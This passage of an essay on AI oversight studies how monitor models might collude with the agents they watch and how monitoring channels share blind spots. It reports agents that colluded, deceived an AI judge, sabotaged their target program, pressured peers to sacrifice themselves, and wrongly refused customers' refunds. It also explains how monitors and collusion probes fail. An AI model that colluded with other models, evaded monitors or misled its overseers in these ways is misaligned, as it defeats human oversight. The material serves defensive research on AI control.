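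The principal could also halve the penalty on the agent, which would lower the necessary reward from 60 to 30 but give the agent less reason to behave. If the principal instead made secret payments so difficult that only 20% of their value arrived, a reward of 20 would be enough.

Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and agents keep to secret bargains, which may explain why firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. He also expects hierarchies to limit supervisors' discretion and rely on impersonal rules. As evidence that supervisors shield the people they watch, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. According to Tirole, the parties in such cases usually exchange something other than money.

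Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added an external auditor to the theory in a 1993 article, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. In their model, an internal auditor may collude with the manager, but an external auditor, who costs extra, does not. The principal can send the external auditor at random, so an internal auditor who takes a bribe risks exposure.

This can save money, as the earlier figures show. Suppose an outside auditor re-examines one in five clean reports and always finds any hidden violation, for which the supervisor pays a penalty of 150. The agent will offer at most 80 for silence, because the auditor will still expose it one time in five. That bribe is worth 48 to the supervisor, who also faces an average penalty of 30. If both parties care only about their average gain, a reward of 18 is therefore enough to make reporting the better choice, compared with 60 before. The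 saving depends on the principal being able to collect the penalty.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a combination of these remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required industrial plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Dishonest auditors could lose their licence, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, but the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use.

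Audit prices supported that view. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Just under half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system with four features:

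- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
- in the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeated measurements earned more, with pay ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

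The researchers also repeated measurements at some plants in the ordinary system. For airborne particles, they compared the share of readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeated measurements just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered at levels that would let a plant pass without attracting attention, whereas honest errors would have scattered them on both sides of the true values. In the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particle limit, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% were over it.

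Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants polluted less in response to the more truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage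 points, which could have been chance. The size of the fall in average pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment cannot show which of the four features mattered most, because the reformed plants received them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who faced rechecks would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The study does provide weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus alone. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but no randomly assigned comparison group received everything except the bonus.

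Some of the false reports may not have been favours to the plants. In the ordinary system, the repeated measurements also found more plants far below the particle limit than the auditors had reported, and a bribed auditor would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. It was probably cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. The reform addressed both favours and skipped measurements by paying auditors enough to cover the work and then checking their results.

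### What could replace a bribe

Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to collude with the plants they audited, because they wanted the plants' fees and the next year's contracts. A monitor model can't collect a fee, and it usually keeps no memory of the agent after the run, so an agent has little to offer it.

Training could make a monitor more inclined to stay silent even if the agent gives it nothing in return. If a developer trains the two together and rewards both when the task succeeds, the monitor loses its reward when it raises a flag that stops the run. The developer can avoid this by keeping the monitor's reward separate from the agent's success.

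Models that take turns as agent and monitor could approve each other's work in return for approval of their own. If two agents review each other's code for the shop, both complete more tasks when both approve everything. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which agents that reviewed each other's work colluded without being told to. It also cites cases of collusion among AI trading agents and among agents that a developer had trained against an overseer.

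A monitor might also want the agent to succeed, perhaps because they have the same goals. This is the most worrying substitute for a bribe because it requires no payment, so making secret payments harder would not prevent it. If a monitor gives the agent's loss a tenth of the weight it gives its own, a stake of 100 counts for only 10, and a modest reward for reporting would outweigh it. But for a copy of the agent that shared its goal completely, the stake would count for the full 100, more than the 60 that a bribe could deliver in the earlier example.

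### Four premises

The argument that monitors will collude with agents rests on four premises:

- the monitor recognises the agent as a fellow model
- it is disposed to favour that model
- the two can coordinate well enough for the favour to help
- nobody notices.

Recognition is the easiest to accept, since a monitor is normally told in its instructions that it is reading an AI agent's record. It is harder for the monitor to work out that the agent is a copy of itself, but models can infer a lot from small clues. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another inferred that the others existed from file paths in the shared package store. Wijk and colleagues report that some then formed teams with agents that had the same task, which they called their "exact duplicates".

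However, a monitor that recognises its own work does not necessarily favour it. Khullar and colleagues found that merely naming a monitor as a patch's author barely changed the scores the monitor gave.

The July agents are better evidence that models may favour one another. Much of their joint research into cheating depended on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks. Several volunteered to try disabling the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the volunteer had no way to restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs while supplying useful information to the others.

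Many of the agents that appeared to sacrifice themselves had little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues describe recruiters that looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to take part. One recruiter argued that an agent's score was already worthless because the agent had seen a flag obtained by cheating, and that its help could save hundreds of others. In Tirole's terms, the agent's own stake was close to zero, so even a slight preference for helping others could have been enough to make it take part.

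The agents also shared the goal of fooling the scorer, whereas a monitor has a different job and normally gains nothing when the agent passes. Nobody had asked the July agents to report on one another. Their behaviour shows that models can help their peers to their own detriment, but not that a model instructed to report its peers would protect them.

*Peer preservation* is a model's effort to protect another model, for example from shutdown or replacement. The test described earlier, in which only the consequence of a flag changes, would measure it directly in a monitor. Mohsin and Rahman provide weaker evidence. They invited agents to join a secret plan to sway a committee's vote and told them they could choose whether to join. By their broader count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. But the invitation included a motive and instructions for the plan, so a model may have joined because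 it tends to follow its prompt.

Coordination is harder for a monitor and an agent than for two agents in conversation. The agent can address the monitor through the transcript, but it usually cannot see the answer, and they may not remember each other afterwards. Even agents that can communicate more easily often fail to coordinate. In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, the plotters had explicit instructions, and groups of two or more had a private channel, but all the plotters voted as planned in only 41% of 1,000 attempts. The July agents invented words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage their shared work, but still had conflicts.

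But a monitor can collude just by saying nothing. Copies of one model have occasionally coordinated in a test. An agent and a monitor with the same goals might not need to coordinate, unless the agent has to know in advance that the monitor will protect it. In that case, the agent is taking a risk. The July agents tried to deceive the AI judge they expected, which suggests that they did not count on it to side with them.

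Whether a colluding monitor escapes notice depends on what else the overseer can see. The monitor can suppress its own flag but not the entry in the storage company's log, unless it also has access to that server. It is most likely to be caught when people later discover a violation some other way and ask why the monitor cleared it. One such case is weak evidence of collusion, because honest monitors miss violations too. But if a monitor normally misses 20% of violations, the chance of it honestly missing six or more out of ten comparable ones is less than 1%.

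Using the same model as agent and monitor makes recognition easier, shared goals more likely and coordination simpler. The four premises are therefore not independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk of collusion between copies. Most of the argument is much weaker when the monitor comes from another developer and reads a record with no model names in it.

### Testing a collusion detector

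An overseer might try to detect collusion with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, much like the activation classifiers that OpenAI runs on its agents. Some published probes had separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman found that these results came mostly from how researchers had tested the probes.

In the main benchmark, three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. Some agents have secret instructions, called a brief, to steer the group towards the other option without anyone noticing. The full benchmark contains 2,500 of these committee discussions and 1,476 discussions in which a board decides whether to accept a flawed code change. The main experiments used copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model.

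One flaw in earlier tests was that they scored discussions after the vote. In a successful plot, the plotters have by definition voted for the wrong option. A rule that flags any discussion with a vote for that option therefore achieved an AUROC of 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The rule detects nothing before the vote, when a warning would still be useful. Language models that read the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

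A more serious flaw was that every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The published probe could not distinguish colluders from these refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. They also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

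They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its honest examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of plots while flagging 1% of the discussions that contained none. It also separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but it could have done so by detecting an extra sentence in the refusers' prompts saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the brief and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in the code reviews and with two larger models, to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe's scores partly reflected the agents' behaviour. Removing that text also gave the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may explain part of the fall.

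The third flaw was an unfair comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of the plots, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote, so a text monitor had little to find. Even a program that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of plots at the same rate of false alarms. A probe can therefore easily outperform a text monitor on these plots and still not be good enough to rely on.

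The test was fairer when agents could choose whether to collude, because colluders and refusers had received the same prompt. A probe trained on their choices still separated the two groups after the researchers removed the brief, with an AUROC of 0.73. As a monitor, the probe caught 45% of plots at a 1% false alarm rate, so if plots are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms.

The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and gave them no brief. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging because a monitor that protects agents of its own accord would also have no brief for the probes to detect. However, the probes may have picked up some other effect of the special training. The agents were also colluding on a vote, and a monitor's silence about a violation might look quite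 different inside the model.

Anyone who buys or builds a collusion detector can ask for the same controls. The tests should include models that refused an invitation to collude and models that cooperated for honest reasons, and the detector should raise its alarm before the outcome is known. A high score without those comparisons is little evidence that the detector recognises a decision to collude.

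### Remedies

Using a monitor from **a different model family** makes it less likely that the monitor shares the agent's goals or recognises its style. Agents running on two different OpenAI models joined in the July attack, so small differences between models may not be enough. Two models from one developer may have been trained similarly, so a model from another developer would be a better choice, if the owner of the records allows it to read them. A developer could also keep several monitors and draw one at random for each run, so that the agent could not make an arrangement with a particular monitor, much as plants in Gujarat could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

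**A separate context** means that the monitor starts a new conversation, has no memory of earlier runs, and receives only the record it has to judge. This takes little effort and reduces both self-attribution bias and the opportunity for bargains. The developer should also remove model names and look for unplanned connections, since the July agents used a package store as a message board. The separation is never complete, because the record still contains the agent's own words, and it doesn't correct a monitor that favors the agent's success even without a shared context.

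Rechecks by people worked in Gujarat as part of the package, but few developers could recheck at the same rate. Repeating 20% of a monitor's judgements on a million runs would mean reading 200,000 transcripts. People can instead plant known violations in ordinary records and count how many the monitor reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for a similar contract, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the supervisor reports it. A monitor that normally misses 20% of violations should miss about ten of 50 planted ones, so 30 misses would clearly indicate a problem. The developer would then have to vary the consequences of a flag to find out whether the problem was collusion.

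**Rewards for verified reports** are the closest match to Tirole's solution. The reports must be verified because a monitor rewarded for every flag would learn to flag everything. Suppose the monitor gains 60 points for a confirmed report and loses 10 for a false alarm. On average, it gains from flagging whenever the chance of a violation is above about 14%. If every flag also shuts the agent down, and the monitor counts that as a loss of 10 points, it will flag only when the chance is above about 29%. It would still report obvious violations but report fewer doubtful ones, and an overseer who tested it only on obvious cases would not notice.

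These calculations treat the monitor as if it wanted the reward, as a human supervisor wants money. But a model receives rewards during training, and they shape how it behaves later, when it may receive none. A monitor might learn to report violations in general, or only those that resemble the cases people verified. Developers should therefore continue the rechecks after training and include kinds of violations the monitor was never rewarded for reporting.

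## Blind spots that all the channels share

Channels can fail together even if no monitor deliberately stays silent. Suppose an overseer has four channels, and each misses 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, all four will miss the same violation only 1 time in 10,000 (0.1⁴). But if a tenth of each channel's misses come from a single cause that disables all four at once, that cause alone hides 1 in 100 violations (0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as many as when the misses are independent.

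Reliability engineers use this reasoning for backup equipment in places such as nuclear plants. They call it the beta-factor model, after β, the share of failures that have a common cause, and it goes back to work by K. N. Fleming in 1975. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If n channels each miss a share q of violations, the share that all of them miss is roughly

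P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as the overseer adds channels, but the first doesn't shrink. The table applies the formula to 10,000 violations, with q and β both at 10%.

| Number of channels | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 181 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 |

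If some misses have a common cause, a fifth channel would catch less than one more violation in every 10,000. Halving the share of misses that have a common cause would let the existing channels catch about 50 more in every 10,000. The 10% figures are only illustrative, and a real cause might disable two or three channels and leave the rest working.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions, and accepting the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

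Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

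Six of the programs never failed, and the others gave correct results on more than 99% of the cases. But on some cases, as many as eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the chance of even one such case would have been less than 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1% of the cases, which is more than any of them did. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

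Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on difficult problems even when they work apart. The programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest, which fits this explanation. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment shows that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent, but it used one small program written by students, so it can't establish how often other programs fail together.

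Knight and Leveson's experiment could not have detected a fault shared by all 28 programs, including the one that supplied the correct answers, though they considered such a fault very unlikely. An overseer of AI agents is in a weaker position, because there is usually no program that supplies correct answers to check the agents against.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

Monitor models have more in common than the students did, since their developers often train them on much of the same text. How often two models agree is a poor measure of how similar their mistakes are, because much of that agreement can be chance. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance.

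Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. It accounts for how confident each model is. If one model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, they agree with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they were equally accurate and spread their wrong answers evenly.

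For example, suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. By chance they would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Unrelated models would score 0, and two that always gave the same answers with full confidence would score 1. Goel and colleagues' measure doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, unlike the older measure it builds on.

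Goel and colleagues used it to study nine models as judges of 39 others. The judges had to decide whether written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

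One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. A monitor that resembles the agent may likewise accept the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so this problem could grow.

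*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with far more models. It compared 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 on a task of matching résumés to jobs. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices would have given about 13% and 33%. Pairs of accurate models had the most similar errors.

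Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An overseer who used both as monitors would have gained almost nothing from the second one on questions like these.

### Does it help to change developers?

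Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors than models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) seems to contradict this. The study measured whether models erred on the same comparisons when choosing the better of two responses. Among six leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

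The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In Kim and colleagues' data, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard but only 2.2 on the second, and the effect on the résumé task could have been chance. Accuracy mattered more on the second leaderboard, where a typical difference in one model's accuracy changed agreement by about 5.5 points.

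Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy when they estimated the company effect, but the averages of 0.42 and 0.40 are not adjusted. The three non-Gemini models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate on average than the Gemini models, at 92% compared with 87%, and their errors correlated with one another at 0.56. Those three pairs raised the average for different companies, so the average for a Gemini model paired with a non-Gemini model must be below 0.42. The effect of accuracy could therefore be hiding a small benefit from changing companies.

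The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. The later study allowed only two answers, so two wrong judges always agreed, and it tested whether they were wrong at the same time. Three Gemini models and 400 comparisons are also a small basis for a general rule about companies.

Other results suggest that the benefit of using different model families depends on the task. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. Hossain and colleagues found a clear family effect among less capable models on one dataset, but on another the correlation was slightly lower within families than across them.

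Changing the level of capability made a bigger difference. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without them. A weak monitor may be more useful when one flag is enough to start an investigation, because the other monitors can't outvote it. The overseer would have to accept its extra false alarms.

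None of these models were reading an agent's transcript, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But they are a good reason for an overseer to test several monitors on the same known violations before assuming that monitors from different companies are independent.

### When every judge is wrong

A common way to summarise a panel is to calculate how many independent judges would be worth as much. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

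n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli calculated that if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The answers counted as correct were those chosen by a majority of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so the judges' answers on some of the 51 items may have been reasonable minority opinions.

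The effective number describes the average loss of information, but it doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. The table shows two invented sets of three monitors, each tested on 100 violations. In both sets, each monitor misses 20 violations and each pair misses eight of the same ones, so every pairwise correlation is 0.25.

| Violations missed by | First set | Second set |
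|---|---|---|
| All three monitors | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one | 36 | 12 |
| None | 56 | 64 |

In both sets, each pair of monitors has eight misses in common, so an overseer who compared the monitors two at a time could not tell the sets apart. But the first set lets eight violations through because every pair misses the same eight, while the second lets none through because the shared misses differ from pair to pair.

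*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models, and measures its size. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, but a similar excess appeared on programming problems. Chen explains the excess with a formula much like the beta-factor model, in which all the models fail together on some problems.

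The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen asked the models 79 multiple-choice science questions, each was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the choices, there were ten that no model got right, so some of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Monitors that only answer yes or no could look better than they are for the same reason, since a monitor that flags a violation by luck may flag clean runs just as readily.

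The average correlation between judges can fall even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues created an artificial problem by reversing the correct answers where a group of judges with the same weakness had supported the other response. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges appeared to be worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4. Yet when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. Overseers therefore need to count the known violations that every channel missed, as well as calculate correlations.

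### Causes that reach beyond the models

Even if every monitor were replaced with a completely different one, other common causes of failure would remain. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI reviewers that must approve risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. One corrupted stream of measurements can mislead three models from three different companies if they all read it. The same applies to channels of different kinds. The table lists six causes and their effects on each channel.

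| Common cause | Environment-side logs | Monitor models | Spot audits | Outcome verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several channels rely on one transcript | Keep working | Fail if they read nothing else | Fail if auditors read nothing else | Fails if the transcript decides what to check |
| Everyone uses one definition of misconduct | Record the events, but nobody looks for them | Fail | Mostly fail | Fails, because no check covers the problem |
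| All records depend on one infrastructure | Fail if an intruder controls it | Fail if it supplies false or incomplete records | Fail for the same reason | Works if someone checks elsewhere |
| Every search has the same scope | Stay unread for omitted runs | Fail for omitted runs | Fail for omitted runs | Works if it covers every run |
| One AI tool reads every record | Keep recording, but the tool may misread them | Fail | Fail where people rely on its summaries | Works if a person or a simple program does it |
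| One developer holds every record | Fail, except for logs that others keep | Depend on the developer to pass on flags | Fail if the developer withholds runs | Works if the other party can check |

A shared definition of misconduct is the hardest of these to notice, because every channel can work as intended and still miss the misconduct. Suppose the online shop also has an agent that answers complaints and aims to close them quickly. The agent starts refusing customers refunds that the shop's policy allows. The shop's list of misconduct covers data theft, unauthorised access and destructive commands. The logs record ordinary messages, and the monitor and auditors find nothing because they both use this list. An outcome check confirms that the agent closed the complaints and that the accounts balance.

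Something similar happened in Olken's study of village roads, where officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives, something the auditors did not check. A shop could reduce the risk by letting some auditors read without a list and report anything they would not want a customer to see. Those auditors would still share many assumptions with the people who wrote the list.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it was outside the search's scope. The message board at OpenAI was vulnerable to infrastructure failure because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

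A single AI tool can affect more channels than its owner intends. If one model monitors the agents live, searches the network logs and writes summaries for the auditors, the same misunderstanding could make all three reports falsely reassuring. The AI analysts in METR's investigation, for example, shared a tendency to adopt the agents' point of view.

He and Yu propose counting the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an unsafe action. If two reviewers must both approve and they use separate data services, the number is two, but it drops to one if both services draw on the same database. For an overseer who investigates any flag, the equivalent number is the fewest causes that would keep every channel from raising one. In the refund example it is one, even though there are four channels.

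They also prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this count if the number of approvals required stays the same, because each new reviewer adds ways to obtain those approvals. The results are mathematical, illustrated with simulations. The count also depends on how complete the list of causes is, since discovering a forgotten common source can lower it but never raise it. An overseer should therefore treat a count of two or three as an upper bound.

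### Estimating what every channel missed

Disagreement between channels is useful evidence of error, but agreement can't rule out an error they all share. If three monitors all rate an upload's risk at 2 out of 10, the true risk may be 2, or it may be 8 and all three may have underrated it by 6. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this kind of shared error can't be identified from the scores alone without further assumptions.

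An overseer therefore needs an outside measurement. If that measurement is unreliable, its mistakes will look like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge, so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

**Capture-recapture** uses the overlap between channels to estimate what they missed. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents and an audit of the same runs finds 30, of which 20 were also among the monitor's 40. The monitor had therefore found 20 of the audit's 30, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all incidents, the total is

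40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the two channels found 50 different incidents, so the estimate implies that there were about ten more that neither found. The overlap could easily have been 18 or 22 by chance, which would have made the estimated total 67 or 55.

This estimate assumes that the channels find incidents independently. If there were another 30 incidents of a kind that neither channel could detect, the real total would be 90. The estimate would still be 60, because the counts of 40, 30 and 20 would not change.

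Even a partial shared blind spot makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 obvious incidents and 50 subtle ones, and each of two channels finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each channel finds 50 incidents, with 34 in common, so the formula gives about 74 instead of 100. If the channels specialise in different kinds of incident, they will have fewer in common and the estimate will be too high. An overseer can learn more by comparing channels that are as different as possible, such as a monitor and customers' complaints.

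Wijk and colleagues compared transcripts with the agents' message board, but this had a similar limit, because agents that never used the board would have been missing from both.

**Planted violations** avoid this problem because the overseer knows how many were planted. The shop could have a tester copy customer records, change tests and misuse passwords in 200 runs, then count how many violations no channel caught. The tester would have to carry out the actions in a safe copy of the system, because editing a transcript would test the monitor and the auditors but leave nothing in the network logs or the final accounts.

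The test covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant. Suppose all the channels together miss two of the 200 planted violations, or 1%. If a tenth of real violations are false statements about refunds, which nobody planted and no channel detects, the real miss rate is about 11%. Planting more violations of the same kinds would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 11%.

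The shop can get some evidence about unfamiliar violations by asking an outsider to invent some without seeing its list. It could also leave one known kind, such as password misuse, out of the monitor's instructions and the auditors' checklist and see whether anybody reports it. If nobody does, other kinds missing from the list may also go unreported. A report would be less informative, because the next unknown kind might be harder to recognise.

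Confirming a very low miss rate also takes an impractical number of planted violations. By the rule of thumb for clean samples, showing that four channels jointly miss fewer than 1 violation in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted violations, with at least one channel catching each of them. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when separately written programs must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify the assumption that they fail independently.

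### People outside the system

Anyone an agent affects can serve as another reporting channel. Customers who did not get their refunds can tell that something is wrong without the shop's list of misconduct, and Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself.

Outsiders affected by an agent's actions often notice nothing, as the Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents showed. Others may have noticed an intrusion but never learned that an AI agent was behind it.

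Developers could make such reports more likely by having agents identify themselves and include a reference number for the run in requests to other companies' systems. A company that found unexpected activity could then report the number. An agent trying to hide would leave the number out, so this would mainly help with mistakes and with agents that misunderstood their permissions. The report should also go to somebody besides the developer, such as a regulator, because otherwise one company could still hold every record of the incident.

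Without waiting for complaints, the shop could telephone 50 randomly chosen customers whose complaints the agent had closed. If the agent had misled 5% of all such customers, the calls would have a 92% chance of reaching at least one of them. The caller should ask an open question, such as "What did the agent tell you?", and compare the answer with the refund policy. Asking only whether customers were satisfied would miss those who believed the agent, since they may think the shop treated them fairly.

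Customers have blind spots too. If an agent's mistake made the billing program add a penny to every order, few customers would notice and none would lose enough to complain. The villagers in Olken's study similarly had little reason to challenge the theft of road materials. The shop would have to find the extra penny by comparing its bills with its price list.
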